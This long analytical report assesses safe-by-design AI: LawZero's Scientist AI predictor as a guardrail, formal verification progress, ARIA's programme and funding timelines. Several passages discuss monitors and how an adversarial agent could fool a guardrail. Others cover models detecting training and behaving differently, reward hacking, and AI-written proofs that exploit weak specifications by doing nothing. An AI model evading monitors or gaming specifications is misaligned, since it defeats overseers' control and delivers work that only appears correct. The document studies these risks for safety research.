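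LawZero replies that facts make better explanations. A faulty switch explains the flickering meter, the customers' complaints and the next repair bill all at once, whereas a model that treats each remark separately needs a longer account. Training that favours short explanations should therefore lead the network to represent the fault itself. This is plausible for switches, because meters provide independent evidence, but less convincing for people's motives or psychological harm, where the record consists almost entirely of claims. The paper treats the point as an assumption that experiments need to test.

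A related objection is that a network may have beliefs that never appear in its answers. Researchers call the problem of getting an AI to report them "eliciting latent knowledge". In Scientist AI, the hidden causes are statements in ordinary language, so people can ask about them directly, and training penalises explanations that don't fit the conclusion. The paper acknowledges that the network might still have beliefs it can't put into words. It argues that these would be dangerous only if they produced a coordinated pattern of false safety estimates, which the theorem is supposed to make rare. This argument therefore depends on the same two unmeasured quantities.

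The posterior might also favour an explanation in which a hidden schemer produced much of the data. The paper argues that predicting a schemer is different from being one. A predictor that assigned that explanation high probability would also predict harm from the schemer, so the guardrail would block more actions. This argument seems right for the exact posterior, but a network that only approximates it could still go wrong.

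Self-fulfilling forecasts also occur outside toy examples. If people trust a system enough, its prediction of an election winner could decide the result, so more than one answer might be accurate. The paper leaves the choice between these answers to the scaffold, which must follow explicit, auditable criteria, such as preferring the answer with the lower predicted harm. This prevents the network from choosing covertly, but it gives considerable power to whoever writes the criteria.

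Moral disagreement raises a similar problem. The training data can show that someone called an act wrong, but not whether it is wrong, and the paper doesn't guarantee that the predictor will find the moral truth. People still have to decide which harms the guardrail should check for.

### Guarding another company's agent

LawZero intends to use the predictor first as a guardrail for other companies' agents. Bengio argues that today's monitors are either small classifiers, which may be too simple to keep up with the agent, or full language models, which may themselves be dishonest. Wiblin said in the interview that Anthropic appeared to be using Claude Mythos Preview to monitor itself. A predictor trained differently would at least be independent of the agent it monitors.

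An honest guardrail wouldn't collude with the agent, but the agent could still fool it. Every neural network makes errors, and Bengio acknowledges that an agent trained separately could learn from past rejections which harmful actions the guardrail misjudges. He calls the fully adversarial case hopeless. Using a guardrail on another company's agent can come close to that case, particularly if the company keeps training the agent with the guardrail in place. The theorem doesn't cover this problem because it concerns how often training produces a dangerous predictor, whereas the agent would be exploiting the ordinary errors of a safe one.

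As a partial remedy, Bengio proposes that the predictor estimate its confidence in each answer, so that the guardrail can reject actions when confidence is low. This would catch some attacks, though an agent could look for cases where the predictor is confident but wrong. The paper argues that such cases become rare with enough training, but only across the questions that normally arise in use, and an agent searching for loopholes asks unusual ones.

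It is also unclear how capable the guardrail has to be. At LawZero's launch in 2025, Bengio said it must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. In April 2026 he told 80,000 Hours that a guardrail needs less computing power than the agent because it specialises in predicting harm. Both statements can be true if specialisation lets the guardrail match the agent's understanding with less computing power. It may do so for dangers that are easy to recognise, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. But to judge whether an unusual switching plan will cause a blackout, the guardrail has to understand the grid about as well as the agent does.

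### Building an agent from the predictor

The longer-term plan is to turn the predictor into an agent. The scaffold would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then use those estimates to choose an action. Bengio believes this can preserve the guarantee if the same network both proposes actions and estimates their harm. Unlike when they guard someone else's agent, developers would then control both parts and could stop the agent from optimising hard where the guardrail is uncertain.

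Bengio said in April that he could extend the mathematics to such an agent. But *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published three months later, proves nothing about agents and leaves their design to future work. LawZero says its current research is directed at agentic extensions. Until it publishes a proof for the agent, the guarantee applies only to the predictor.

A practical objection is that a system that never learns by acting will be worse at acting. Wiblin points out that earlier language models knew a great deal but struggled to navigate a web page until they had much more training. Bengio replies that Scientist AI can learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next. It could also choose useful experiments by estimating how much each would reduce its uncertainty, and the guardrail would block dangerous ones.

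Records may be enough for common tasks, but a new agent makes its own mistakes, and other agents' records may not show how to recover from them. Companies now deal with this by letting the agent practise and rewarding success. If LawZero did the same, its safety argument would no longer hold because, according to the paper, training the predictor on feedback from its own actions reintroduces the pressure the design is meant to exclude. The predictor could learn from new experience only in a later training run, unless someone finds a way to update the network continually without reintroducing that pressure.

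### Experiments so far

LawZero does not appear to have published results from a working Scientist AI. The one experiment described in LawZero's *Research* tested existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. While a model processed one sentence, the researchers either masked some of its internal activations, which imitates a training technique called dropout, or added random noise to them. They then asked the model multiple-choice questions, such as which sentence it had been processing when they did this.

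All the models could easily detect and locate the disturbance, often with perfect accuracy. After seeing examples in the prompt, they could also learn to tell masking from noise. Qwen3-32B could do this to some extent without examples, and did better as the disturbance grew stronger. Because developers use dropout during training, a model might recognise that it is in training and behave differently. This supports LawZero's concern about existing models, but doesn't test its proposed alternative, Scientist AI.

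Bengio described two kinds of experiment to 80,000 Hours. In one, LawZero would train small models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch with the new objective. In the other, it would continue training a strong existing model on the rewritten data and check whether deception decreases without a loss of capability. He expects the first versions to be "scrappy" and probably not to meet all the mathematical conditions.

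The paper also proposes testing whether the predictor separates truth from opinion. Researchers could ask whether a claim is true and whether a particular person would make it, then check that the answers differ where they should. They could also rephrase or translate a question to see whether the probability stays the same, and look for contradictions between answers.

The small models would test the theorem better, because researchers could train many of them from different random weights and look for dangerous predictors with similar losses. Continuing to train an existing model would do more to persuade companies, since it would quickly show whether a capable model becomes more honest. But Bengio acknowledges that the guarantee requires training from scratch, so even a very good result from continued training would be ordinary test evidence.

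## Measuring how far formal proof now reaches

LawZero's guarantee depends on two quantities that nobody has measured. Progress in formal proof is easier to track, because a proof checker either accepts a proof or rejects it. But people call very different achievements "verified", so a forecaster should ask four things about each one:

- **Size.** How many lines of code, or how many parameters of a neural network, does the proof cover?
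- **Human effort.** How much expert work did each line take?
- **Strength of the property.** Does the proof show that the program does everything it should, or only that it avoids one kind of error?
- **The specification.** Did anyone check that it describes what people want?

### What people proved by hand

The usual baseline is seL4, a microkernel, which is the core part of an operating system that has to run with full privileges. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C code and that the proof that it meets its specification runs to about 480,000 lines. The team spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, 11 proving it correct and another nine improving the proof tools. At 2,000 working hours a year, the 11 person-years of proof work come to about 2.2 hours per line of code.

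The team proved unusually strong properties of the kernel: that it does everything its specification requires, that it enforces its access rules, and that the compiled program behaves as the C code does. The last proof means nobody has to trust the compiler.

The table compares seL4 with other systems that people had verified by 2017. The person-years leave out work on tools.

| System | Lines | Person-years | Speed |
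|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | 10,000 of code, 480,000 of proof | 13 | About 10% slower than a similar unverified kernel |
| CompCert compiler | 42,000 of code and proof | 3 | Its programs run 12% slower than those from a standard compiler |
| FSCQ file system | 24,000 of code and proof | Under 5 | 80% of an unverified system's speed |
| certiKOS hypervisor | 2,000 of code, 18,500 of proof | 1 | Less than twice as slow on most tests |
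| Quark web browser | 5,500 of code and proof | 0.5 | 24% slower |

CompCert took much less work than seL4, and Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons. The definition of a correct compiler fits in one sentence (the program it produces must behave like the program it was given), but the definition of a correct microkernel is long. CompCert also works in more than ten separate passes, each with its own proof, whereas the parts of a microkernel depend on one another. Software for controlling a power grid looks more like seL4 in both respects.

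Properties weaker than full correctness can be proved for much larger programs. Facebook's tool Infer can process millions of lines of code, and it checks the company's whole Android and iOS code base in four hours, but it rules out only two kinds of error. In 2017, the tools that could establish full correctness had reached programs of about 100,000 lines.

### What the attackers could not do

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a direct test of whether proofs keep attackers out. Its HACMS programme (high-assurance cyber-military systems) worked on several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two people. Professional attackers began with six weeks of unrestricted access to the vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. In one demonstration they took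 control of the quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer.

The researchers then replaced most of the quadcopter's software, partly using a new programming language that rules out memory errors. They proved that the quadcopter would ignore any message without valid credentials and would eventually act on any valid message that reached it. The attackers had another six weeks with the new source code and could not break in.

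In the next, harder trial, the researchers added an unverified camera application, running on Linux, and used seL4 to separate it from the flight software. The attackers received full administrator rights over the Linux side. They destroyed the camera application, once while the quadcopter was flying, but could not get out of their partition or disturb the flight. The helicopter passed the same security test, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

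This is good evidence for isolating untrusted software, which could include an AI agent. But it comes from tests by one team of attackers, under rules that excluded physical access and assumed that the hardware was correct. Isolation also helps less when the untrusted software has to do the important work. The helicopter can fly without its camera application, but a grid agent has to send commands to the switches. seL4 can't check whether an authorised command is wise, so the operator would still need a gatekeeper.

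CompCert's history shows that the remaining errors tend to be outside what was proved. In 2011, researchers who tested C compilers with random programs reported 325 bugs. The few in CompCert were in a part that nobody had verified and in its model of the hardware. In the verified middle of the compiler, about six years of processor time turned up none of the errors they had found in every other compiler they tested.

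### Proofs that AI writes

An AI can now do much of the work that took the seL4 team 11 years of labour. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested ordinary language models on "vericoding", which means writing a program together with a proof that it meets a given specification. The procedure is simple:

1. The model receives the specification, with blanks where the code and proof belong, and fills them in.
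2. A filter looks for known tricks, such as Lean's "sorry", a placeholder that lets an unproved claim through.
3. The verification software checks the completed file.
4. If either check fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, usually up to five attempts in all.

A mistake by the model therefore costs only time, so long as the filter and the verification software work.

The first big success for this kind of loop was in proving mathematical theorems. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which used reinforcement learning on the proof checker's verdicts, solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 broke hard theorems into smaller claims that it could prove separately. By August 2025, according to Bursuc and colleagues, Seed-Prover had proved 99.6% of the problems in MiniF2F, a standard test set on which the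 best score in mid-2024 was about 50%. It also solved more than half of PutnamBench, a harder set, and, with the help of a geometry program, five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad. These results are more than a year old, so they are a lower limit on what AI can prove now.

Working software is harder to verify than mathematics. Once a checker accepts the proof of a theorem, the work is finished, provided the formal statement says what the mathematician meant. Software has to run on real hardware alongside unverified programs, and people keep changing it, which can invalidate the proof. There was also much less material to learn from. Before 2025, collections of formal theorems contained more than 100,000 examples, while the largest collections for verified software had fewer than 1,000.

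Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 specifications. AI models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verification tool for Rust) and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so these rates don't show how much easier Dafny is than Lean. Of the 6,368 Lean tasks that passed the quality checks, 4,006 came from a source whose tasks often require several functions to work together. None of the Dafny tasks came from that source.

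The languages also differ in how much software must be trusted. Dafny and Verus pass much of the reasoning to an automatic solver, a large and complicated program. In Lean, the author has to supply more of the proof, but a much smaller program can check it. The 82% result for Dafny therefore relies on far more software than the 300-line Metamath checker that Tegmark and Omohundro cite.

Bursuc and colleagues report that success on an easier Dafny test, in which the model only adds the hints the verifier needs to check an existing program, rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the 96% counts every task that at least one of several models solved. The best single model reached about 89%, which is still a large improvement, and an engineer using one model should expect that lower figure.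 The rates for vericoding may pool several models in the same way.

The main limit is size. Most of the vericoding tasks require only one function. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes one of the larger results, in which VeriStruct verified nearly all the functions in 11 Rust modules, including hash maps and other common data structures. Tegmark said in November 2025 that his team was verifying the messaging app Signal. If the team finishes, the result will be much better evidence about real software than another benchmark gain, especially if the team also reports how many hours of human work it took.

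AI has brought the human effort per line close to zero for single functions, but none of these results shows an AI proving full correctness for a system as large as seL4. Such a proof would be worth watching for, because a grid controller will consist of many functions whose proofs have to fit together.

### Proofs about neural networks

Proofs about neural networks are much less advanced than proofs about ordinary code. Programmers can organise code to make it easy to reason about, but a trained network is a mass of numbers with no such organisation. Researchers mostly prove local robustness, meaning that a small change to one particular input can't change the network's answer.

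A verifier works through the network layer by layer and calculates the lowest and highest value each neuron could take. For example, suppose a tiny network takes a sensor value x between 0 and 1 and sounds an alarm if its output exceeds 0.6. Two neurons each pass on x, and the output is the first neuron's value minus the second's, so the true output is always zero. If the verifier keeps only the limits for each neuron, it calculates that both lie between 0 and 1 and that the output lies between −1 and 1, so it can't rule out an alarm.

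The verifier can then split the range of x into two halves, 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1. In each half, the output must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. This is below 0.6, so the verifier has proved that the alarm never sounds. A better verifier also tracks how each neuron depends on x, so the two terms cancel and it doesn't need to split the range.

Real networks are harder to verify because many of their neurons output zero when their input is negative. If a neuron's input could be either positive or negative, the verifier must accept a looser limit or consider both cases, and 100 such neurons could produce 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Tools therefore trade precision for speed. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes a tool that calculates precise limits in the early layers and uses faster, rougher methods in the deeper ones.

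Researchers compare their tools every year in a public competition. Eleven teams submitted tools in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, up from the eight that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted a year earlier. The winner in 2026 was α,β-CROWN, which combines limits that depend on the input with splitting. In the main part of the competition it settled 94% of 3,373 problems, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. Some of its results were:

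| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changing chosen pixels slightly doesn't change the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Predictors of power flow on a grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | Predictions break the grid's limits by no more than a set tolerance | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | All inputs in a region around a sentence get the intended label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
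| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing every pixel by up to 1/255 doesn't change the label | 123 | 0 | 77 |

VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, but each proof covers only one image and small changes to it, so the network's size indicates little about how much of its behaviour has been proved. The test dates from 2022, and the competition has used no larger network in the four years since. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, a 2021 textbook, reported successes on networks of up to a million neurons, again mostly for the robustness of image classifiers.

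The transformers are a better guide to frontier AI, because large language models have the same basic architecture. The transformers tested had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The winner's score of 123 out of 200 understates its success on typical images, because the researchers who set the problems had removed those that were easy to prove. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. That claim deserves little weight, because the problem set contains few known counterexamples that could expose a false proof, and ACT made errors on other problems.

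Another weakness, suggested by ACT's result, is that users have to trust the verifier. Verifiers are large programs that use rounded arithmetic, and usually no small checker confirms their conclusions. In the main part of the competition, the organisers recorded one answer from the winner and 94 from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

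AI is also helping to build these tools. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, and its creators built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers their accuracy. On a standard set of small images, a network trained to withstand pixel changes of 2/255 labelled 84% of the images correctly, and researchers could prove the label robust for 66%. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%. Across six such networks, the winning tool failed to settle about 5% of 60,000 verification problems within 1,000 seconds each.

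Frontier models are far beyond the reach of these proofs. The largest model in LawZero's experiment on existing language models had 32 billion parameters, 230 times as many as VGG-16 and more than 400,000 times as many as the transformers in the competition. Even if computers became fast enough to handle models of that size, researchers would not know what to prove. They can easily write "the label doesn't change" as a formula, but nobody has a formula for "the model never helps an attacker".

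One of the sentence classifiers, for example, is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only what the small classifier does with those numbers. A user could phrase the question in a way that the language model turns into numbers outside the verified region.

Verifying small networks can still be useful. The power-flow predictors in the competition do part of a grid operator's work, and the properties to be verified concern real limits, such as the load on each line. Other competition problems involved certificates for physical systems, like the risk score for the power line. A gatekeeper also needs a proof only about each proposed plan, not the whole agent.

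### Turning what a network has learned into code

Because large networks are hard to verify, Tegmark proposes not deploying them. In *Provably Safe AI*, he suggests using powerful networks to discover new algorithms, then expressing those algorithms as ordinary code with a proof. He says that if Bengio worked out how to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write the program and then verify it, rather than put him in the rocket to steer.

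The direct evidence for this comes from small networks, including the addition example that Tegmark called a toy. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which Tegmark co-authored, also describes work on producing programs by studying the insides of trained networks. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) belongs to the same line of research and concerns attention, the mechanism that transformers use to relate one part of their input to another. Explaining a component is useful, but it falls far short of producing a program that could replace the whole model.

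The vericoding results provide stronger evidence, though for a slightly different idea. If an AI can write both a program and its proof, nobody has to work out what the network learned. The program doesn't have to work the way the network does, because the proof applies to the program. Tegmark's plan therefore depends less on progress in understanding networks than it first appears to.

Nobody knows how much of a network's knowledge people could recover this way. Tegmark conjectures that the share grows with intelligence, since cats can't write code and people can put a modest part of what they know into programs. But people can't write down how they recognise faces or detect sarcasm, and greater intelligence may not change that. An AI could probably turn a method for balancing electricity supply and demand into code, because engineers can specify the result. It would have more trouble coding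 its judgement of whether an electricity trader is bluffing. An operator who ran only the verified code would lose that part of the AI's ability.

### The specification becomes the bottleneck

If AI had written the proofs for seL4, its developers might have saved most of the 11 person-years they spent on them. They would still have had to decide what a correct microkernel does. As proofs take less human effort, deciding what counts as correct takes up a larger share of the work.

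Suppose the grid operator has two lists before a storm, one of hospitals on threatened power lines and one of hospitals without a backup generator. It wants a program that finds the hospitals on both lists, so that it can send them generators. The specification has two conditions:

1. Every hospital in the result is on both lists.
2. No hospital appears in the result twice.

An AI writes this program:

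```
def hospitals_at_risk(threatened, no_generator):
    return []
```

The program always returns an empty list, so the operator sends no generators. The proof is still valid, and any checker will accept it, because an empty list contains no hospital that could break either condition.

This mistake is realistic. Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, describes a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two lists. It had the same two conditions, and expert reviewers had rated it "strong". Requiring that an item appear in the result if *and only if* it is on both lists fixes the specification.

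A search for provable programs can favour those that exploit gaps in a specification, just as a search for cheap switching plans can favour those that exploit gaps in a world model. In the experiments of Bursuc and colleagues, the model could rewrite its program to make the proof easier, and when a specification is weak, the easiest program to prove correct may be one that does nothing. When they inspected a random sample of the specifications they had translated between languages, they found a handful with trivial solutions, so some of the successes in their benchmark may be programs that meet the specification without doing the intended task.

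Software can catch some weak specifications before anyone writes the program. Lahiri describes a method that starts from examples with known answers. If the lists are [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the right answer is [2, 3], and a good specification should accept it. The method then substitutes a wrong answer, such as an empty list, and checks whether the specification rejects it. The two conditions above would fail this test. In one evaluation, the method found three specifications that experts had labelled wrongly and two that were inconsistent. The method can find only the kinds of mistakes that somebody thought to include among the wrong answers.

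No automatic test can settle what the user wanted. "Remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]" could mean [1, 2, 3, 4] or, if every repeated number should go, [1, 3, 4]. Both readings lead to consistent specifications and correct proofs. A system called TiCoder deals with this by showing the user examples on which its candidate programs disagree and asking which answer is right. In a small study of 15 professional developers working on short programming tasks, it raised the share of AI-written programs that they correctly judged as right or wrong from 40% to 84%.

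AI can also draft the specifications, but in an early test on real bugs from large Java projects, conditions written by language models of GPT-4's generation caught only about one in eight. Newer models probably do better, though a person still has to decide whether the draft is right.

TiCoder works because a developer can see at a glance whether [2, 3] is the right answer. A grid engineer asked to approve an example of a good switching plan often can't tell without running a simulation, and the simulation may omit the same dangers as the world model used in the proof.

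## Estimating when a safe-by-design system could match the frontier

Safe-by-design AI has no series of general systems to measure, so forecasters can't extend a trend in time horizons as they can for autonomous AI. The forecast has to start from how much money the people trying to build such a system have, whether they have kept to earlier plans, and what they still have to do. Most of the public evidence comes from ARIA and LawZero. ARIA is building tools for checking the work of any AI, while LawZero wants to train a new kind of model, so only LawZero has to catch up with the frontier companies.

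### How ARIA changed course

ARIA published its plan in early 2024 and began work in the middle of the year, with £59 million for the whole programme. Some teams would build the languages and software for writing world models, specifications and proofs, and others would train AI to use them. A third group would build products around a gatekeeper for uses such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecoms. ARIA hoped that successful products would help create a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

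ARIA budgeted £18 million for the AI training, almost a third of the total, and intended to give it to a single non-profit with strong governance and security. It paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. In November 2025, shortly before the deadline, it cancelled the competition.

David Dalrymple, who was running the programme, explains the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary commercial progress would soon supply many of the skills ARIA wanted from the non-profit, and that he would probably reject every applicant. He mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, who suggested stopping straight away.

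ARIA moved the £18 million into the toolkit. It then cancelled the second round of funding for applications in physical industries, though teams already at work could finish. ARIA explained that the applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way to release powerful AI than a general chatbot. That plan assumed that companies might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available, and ARIA concluded that events had disproved this assumption.

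By May 2026 Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, had replaced Dalrymple as director, and he had become its technical adviser. The new thesis published that month gives another reason for the change. ARIA now thinks countries are less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time, so it aims to make society more resilient instead, starting with cybersecurity.

The programme ends in December 2027. ARIA's current call for proposals offers funding for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, which teams will build in eight-week sprints while a separate team attacks the results. In early December 2026, ARIA had still not announced the winners of an earlier cybersecurity call that closed on 1 July. Verified software by the end of 2027 is still realistic, given the short sprints and recent progress in AI-written proofs. ARIA is no longer trying to finish a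 guaranteed controller for a power grid by then.

### Whether AI progress hurt or helped the plan

The pessimistic reading is that AI capabilities advanced faster than ARIA's plan. ARIA wanted to show governments and companies a safe way to deploy powerful AI while they were still deciding how to do it, but the companies deployed it without waiting. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration is now a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power grids and water systems use in place of dedicated wires. The firewall would help a grid operator keep intruders out, but it wouldn't show whether the operator's own AI was sending sensible commands to the switches.

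The optimistic reading is that the frontier companies gave ARIA a tool it would otherwise have had to pay for. ARIA can use their models to write proofs without having to trust the models. It cites an Epoch AI experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, which is more code than the seL4 microkernel contains. The same work would take human engineers an estimated two to 17 weeks. Dalrymple also expects ARIA's open-source tools to help the companies, because a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests and therefore gives a better training signal. Models trained this way would then be better at using the tools.

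Both readings are right, but they apply to different thresholds. AI that can write proofs brings a guaranteed system in one real domain closer, because proof used to be one of the parts that took the most work. It does much less for adoption, which depends on the agreement ARIA now thinks is less likely. ARIA also lists as an open question whether it can assume frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. A proof checker would catch a false proof from an untrustworthy model, but not a specification the model had weakened without anyone noticing.

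ARIA's record is also a reason to be cautious about schedules. Within two years of starting, the programme changed its main goals, for good reasons, and dropped the demonstrations from which forecasters would have learned most about physical industries. LawZero is younger and could easily change its goals too.

### LawZero's money and schedule

LawZero began in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts the sum at $40 million, which is about the same amount if that figure is in Canadian dollars. *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported in February 2026 that the Canadian government had signed a letter of intent to support LawZero, which was raising money to grow to more than 200 staff. By April it had about US$35 million from philanthropists. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he was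 negotiating with several governments and expected to have hundreds of millions fairly soon.

In September LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million (roughly US$215 million at 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar). The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada, which LawZero is setting up with the companies Hypertec and 5C. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) left out the words "up to". Those words matter to a forecaster because the announcement doesn't say how much LawZero will receive each year or on what conditions. LawZero does not appear to have announced any more funding or computing power since October, or a working prototype.

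Bengio said in April that "the coming year or two" would require a lot of engineering, which suggests a working system between spring 2027 and spring 2028. Be Giant reported in November that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The article is promotional, but the date fits what Bengio said.

In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio also says the Hugging Face attack made him expect serious trouble earlier, and that LawZero has shifted its research towards goals that could have an effect sooner. He wants to show that a different way of training AI can avoid reward hacking, in which a system cheats on its task and tries to hide it. The shift makes a demonstration in 2027 more likely, but it also makes the first demonstration more likely to use a small or adapted model that doesn't meet the conditions of LawZero's proof.

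Bengio said that training a frontier-scale Scientist AI from scratch would cost billions of dollars and that LawZero couldn't do it alone. He plans to use a cheaper proof of concept to persuade companies, governments or philanthropists to pay for it. The date therefore depends on their decision, which they will probably make after seeing results that don't exist yet.

Investors will put very large sums into small AI teams. UA.News' *Jeff Dean’s AI startup raises $1.2 billion* reports that Discovery Loop, a company of 43 people co-founded by Google's former chief scientist, raised $1.2 billion in its first funding round to build AI for machine learning, science and engineering. That is more than five times what Canada and Germany have promised LawZero. But LawZero is a non-profit and can't offer investors a return, so it has to look for the billions it needs among fewer people.

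### Whether it will arrive too late

Bengio disagrees with critics who say Scientist AI will arrive too late, because LawZero can build it with the same neural network designs, basic training algorithm and raw text as today's models. Only the training objective and the way the data is prepared are different. If a company finds a better way to give models memory, for instance, LawZero can use it too. Bengio therefore thinks that the work will take much less than a decade and that the main shortage is computing power.

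This is a good reason to doubt that safe-by-design AI needs decades of separate research. It is less convincing about the most recent progress, because companies don't publish everything they learn, and because they have made agents better at long tasks partly by rewarding successful actions, a method that LawZero's safety argument rules out.

A company could adopt the design much faster than LawZero could build it at full scale. Bengio thinks the leading companies have the money to do this but can't spare the attention, because they are competing so hard to make small improvements to their current methods. Wiblin suggested that a company falling behind might take the risk, since it would have less to lose, and Bengio found this plausible. The date would then depend on that company's budget, and estimates based on LawZero's funds would put it much too late.

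### How long a small budget takes to catch up

Suppose that training a model with a certain capability costs C today, and that better chips and algorithms make the same capability g times cheaper each year. After t years it costs C/gᵗ. A programme with a budget B can afford it once C/gᵗ has fallen to B, which takes

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g) years

For example, a frontier model might cost $1 billion to train. With the $35 million that LawZero had in April, the wait would then be about 3 years if costs fall threefold each year and 1.9 years if they fall sixfold. The $1 billion and both rates are illustrative assumptions, so the results show how much the budget matters but aren't forecasts.

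The government money shortens the wait, but LawZero can't spend it all on one training run because it also has to pay for staff and experiments.

| Money for the training run | Costs fall 3× a year | Costs fall 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| $35 million (all the money raised by April 2026) | 3.1 years | 1.9 years |
| $72 million (a third of the government money) | 2.4 years | 1.5 years |
| $215 million (all of the government money) | 1.4 years | 0.9 years |

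If the model costs $3 billion, which is closer to Bengio's "billions", every wait in the table grows by one year at the slower rate and 0.6 years at the faster one.

These waits are right only if LawZero already knows how to train the system. If it needs until 2028 to get the method working, having enough money in 2027 won't bring the date forward. The engineering can happen while costs fall, so the date depends on whichever takes longer.

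### Why the frontier will have moved

The formula gives the time needed to match today's best models. With $72 million and costs falling threefold a year, LawZero could train the equivalent of a December 2026 frontier model 2.4 years later, in spring 2029. The frontier companies will also have improved their models by then. If agents' time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will be about 150 times longer.

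If LawZero's budget and the companies' budgets all stay the same, LawZero remains 2.4 years behind indefinitely. If the companies double their spending every year while LawZero's spending stays flat, the effective computing power of their models grows sixfold each year, and that of LawZero's models grows threefold. LawZero then makes only 61% (ln(3)/ln(6)) as much progress each year as the companies do, so its lag grows by almost five months a year.

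Faster progress in efficiency doesn't close the gap either. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the lag is shorter, but the frontier companies still have the same proportional advantage in computing power. They may also benefit from the improvements sooner, since they make many of the discoveries themselves.

The formula also gives the budget needed to stay close to the frontier, meaning no more than a year behind. A programme has to spend at least 1/g of what the frontier companies spent on a comparable model the year before. If they spent $1 billion, it needs about $333 million at the slower rate or $167 million at the faster one. These sums are similar to LawZero's whole government commitment, but the programme would need that much for every new generation, and the amount would rise with the companies' spending.

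A general safe-by-design system will therefore come close to the frontier only if somebody funds it at close to the companies' scale or the frontier slows down, because falling costs alone are not enough. Each year of a pause in frontier training would reduce the lag by up to a year, provided that work on the safe design continued.

ARIA's approach avoids this race because a gatekeeper can check plans from whichever frontier model is best at the time. The delay comes from having to produce a world model and a specification for each use. A grid operator could get a very capable AI with a guarantee for its switching plans, but guaranteeing plans for gas pipelines would require a new world model and specification. ARIA's tools could therefore plausibly produce a guaranteed system for one domain, but they are poorly suited to producing a general one.

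### What safety costs in performance

The performance cost of safety is the capability, money or time that people give up to obtain a safety property. If a safe design needs k times as much computing power to reach the same capability, the formula becomes

t = ln(k × C/B) / ln(g)

A design that needs twice the computing power takes 0.6 years longer to catch up at the slower rate and 0.4 years longer at the faster one. If it needs ten times as much, the delays are 2.1 and 1.3 years.

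Nobody has measured k for Scientist AI. Bengio expects training to cost about as much as it does for an ordinary model. He thinks the result could be more capable, because the system has to support its conclusions with structured arguments and because models that learn causes should cope better with unfamiliar situations. If he is right, k is below one and the wait is shorter. Wiblin was sceptical, since companies would presumably be investing in the method if it made models more capable. Bengio replied that they hadn't seen the mathematics, which he had not yet published. That was a fair reply in April 2026, but it becomes weaker the longer companies have the paper without acting on it.

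The performance lost to safe design probably varies by task. Scientist AI might lose none when it estimates whether a transformer will fail, but a great deal when it has to work through an unfamiliar control system by trial and error, because it can't train on the results of its own actions. A forecast therefore needs results on agents' tasks as well as on questions with known answers.

Wiblin estimated, and Bengio agreed, that using Scientist AI as a guardrail would roughly double the computing bill, because it requires training a second model about as capable as the agent. The extra cost could be small for a company that already uses one large model to monitor another. The doubling estimate covers only computing, so it leaves out the value lost when the guardrail blocks good plans.

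Older safety methods have caused performance losses ranging from minor to severe. Programs built with the verified compiler CompCert run about 12% slower than those from a standard compiler, while image classifiers trained to be easy to verify can lose a large part of their accuracy. These systems are too different from Scientist AI to provide a more precise estimate of how much performance it would lose.

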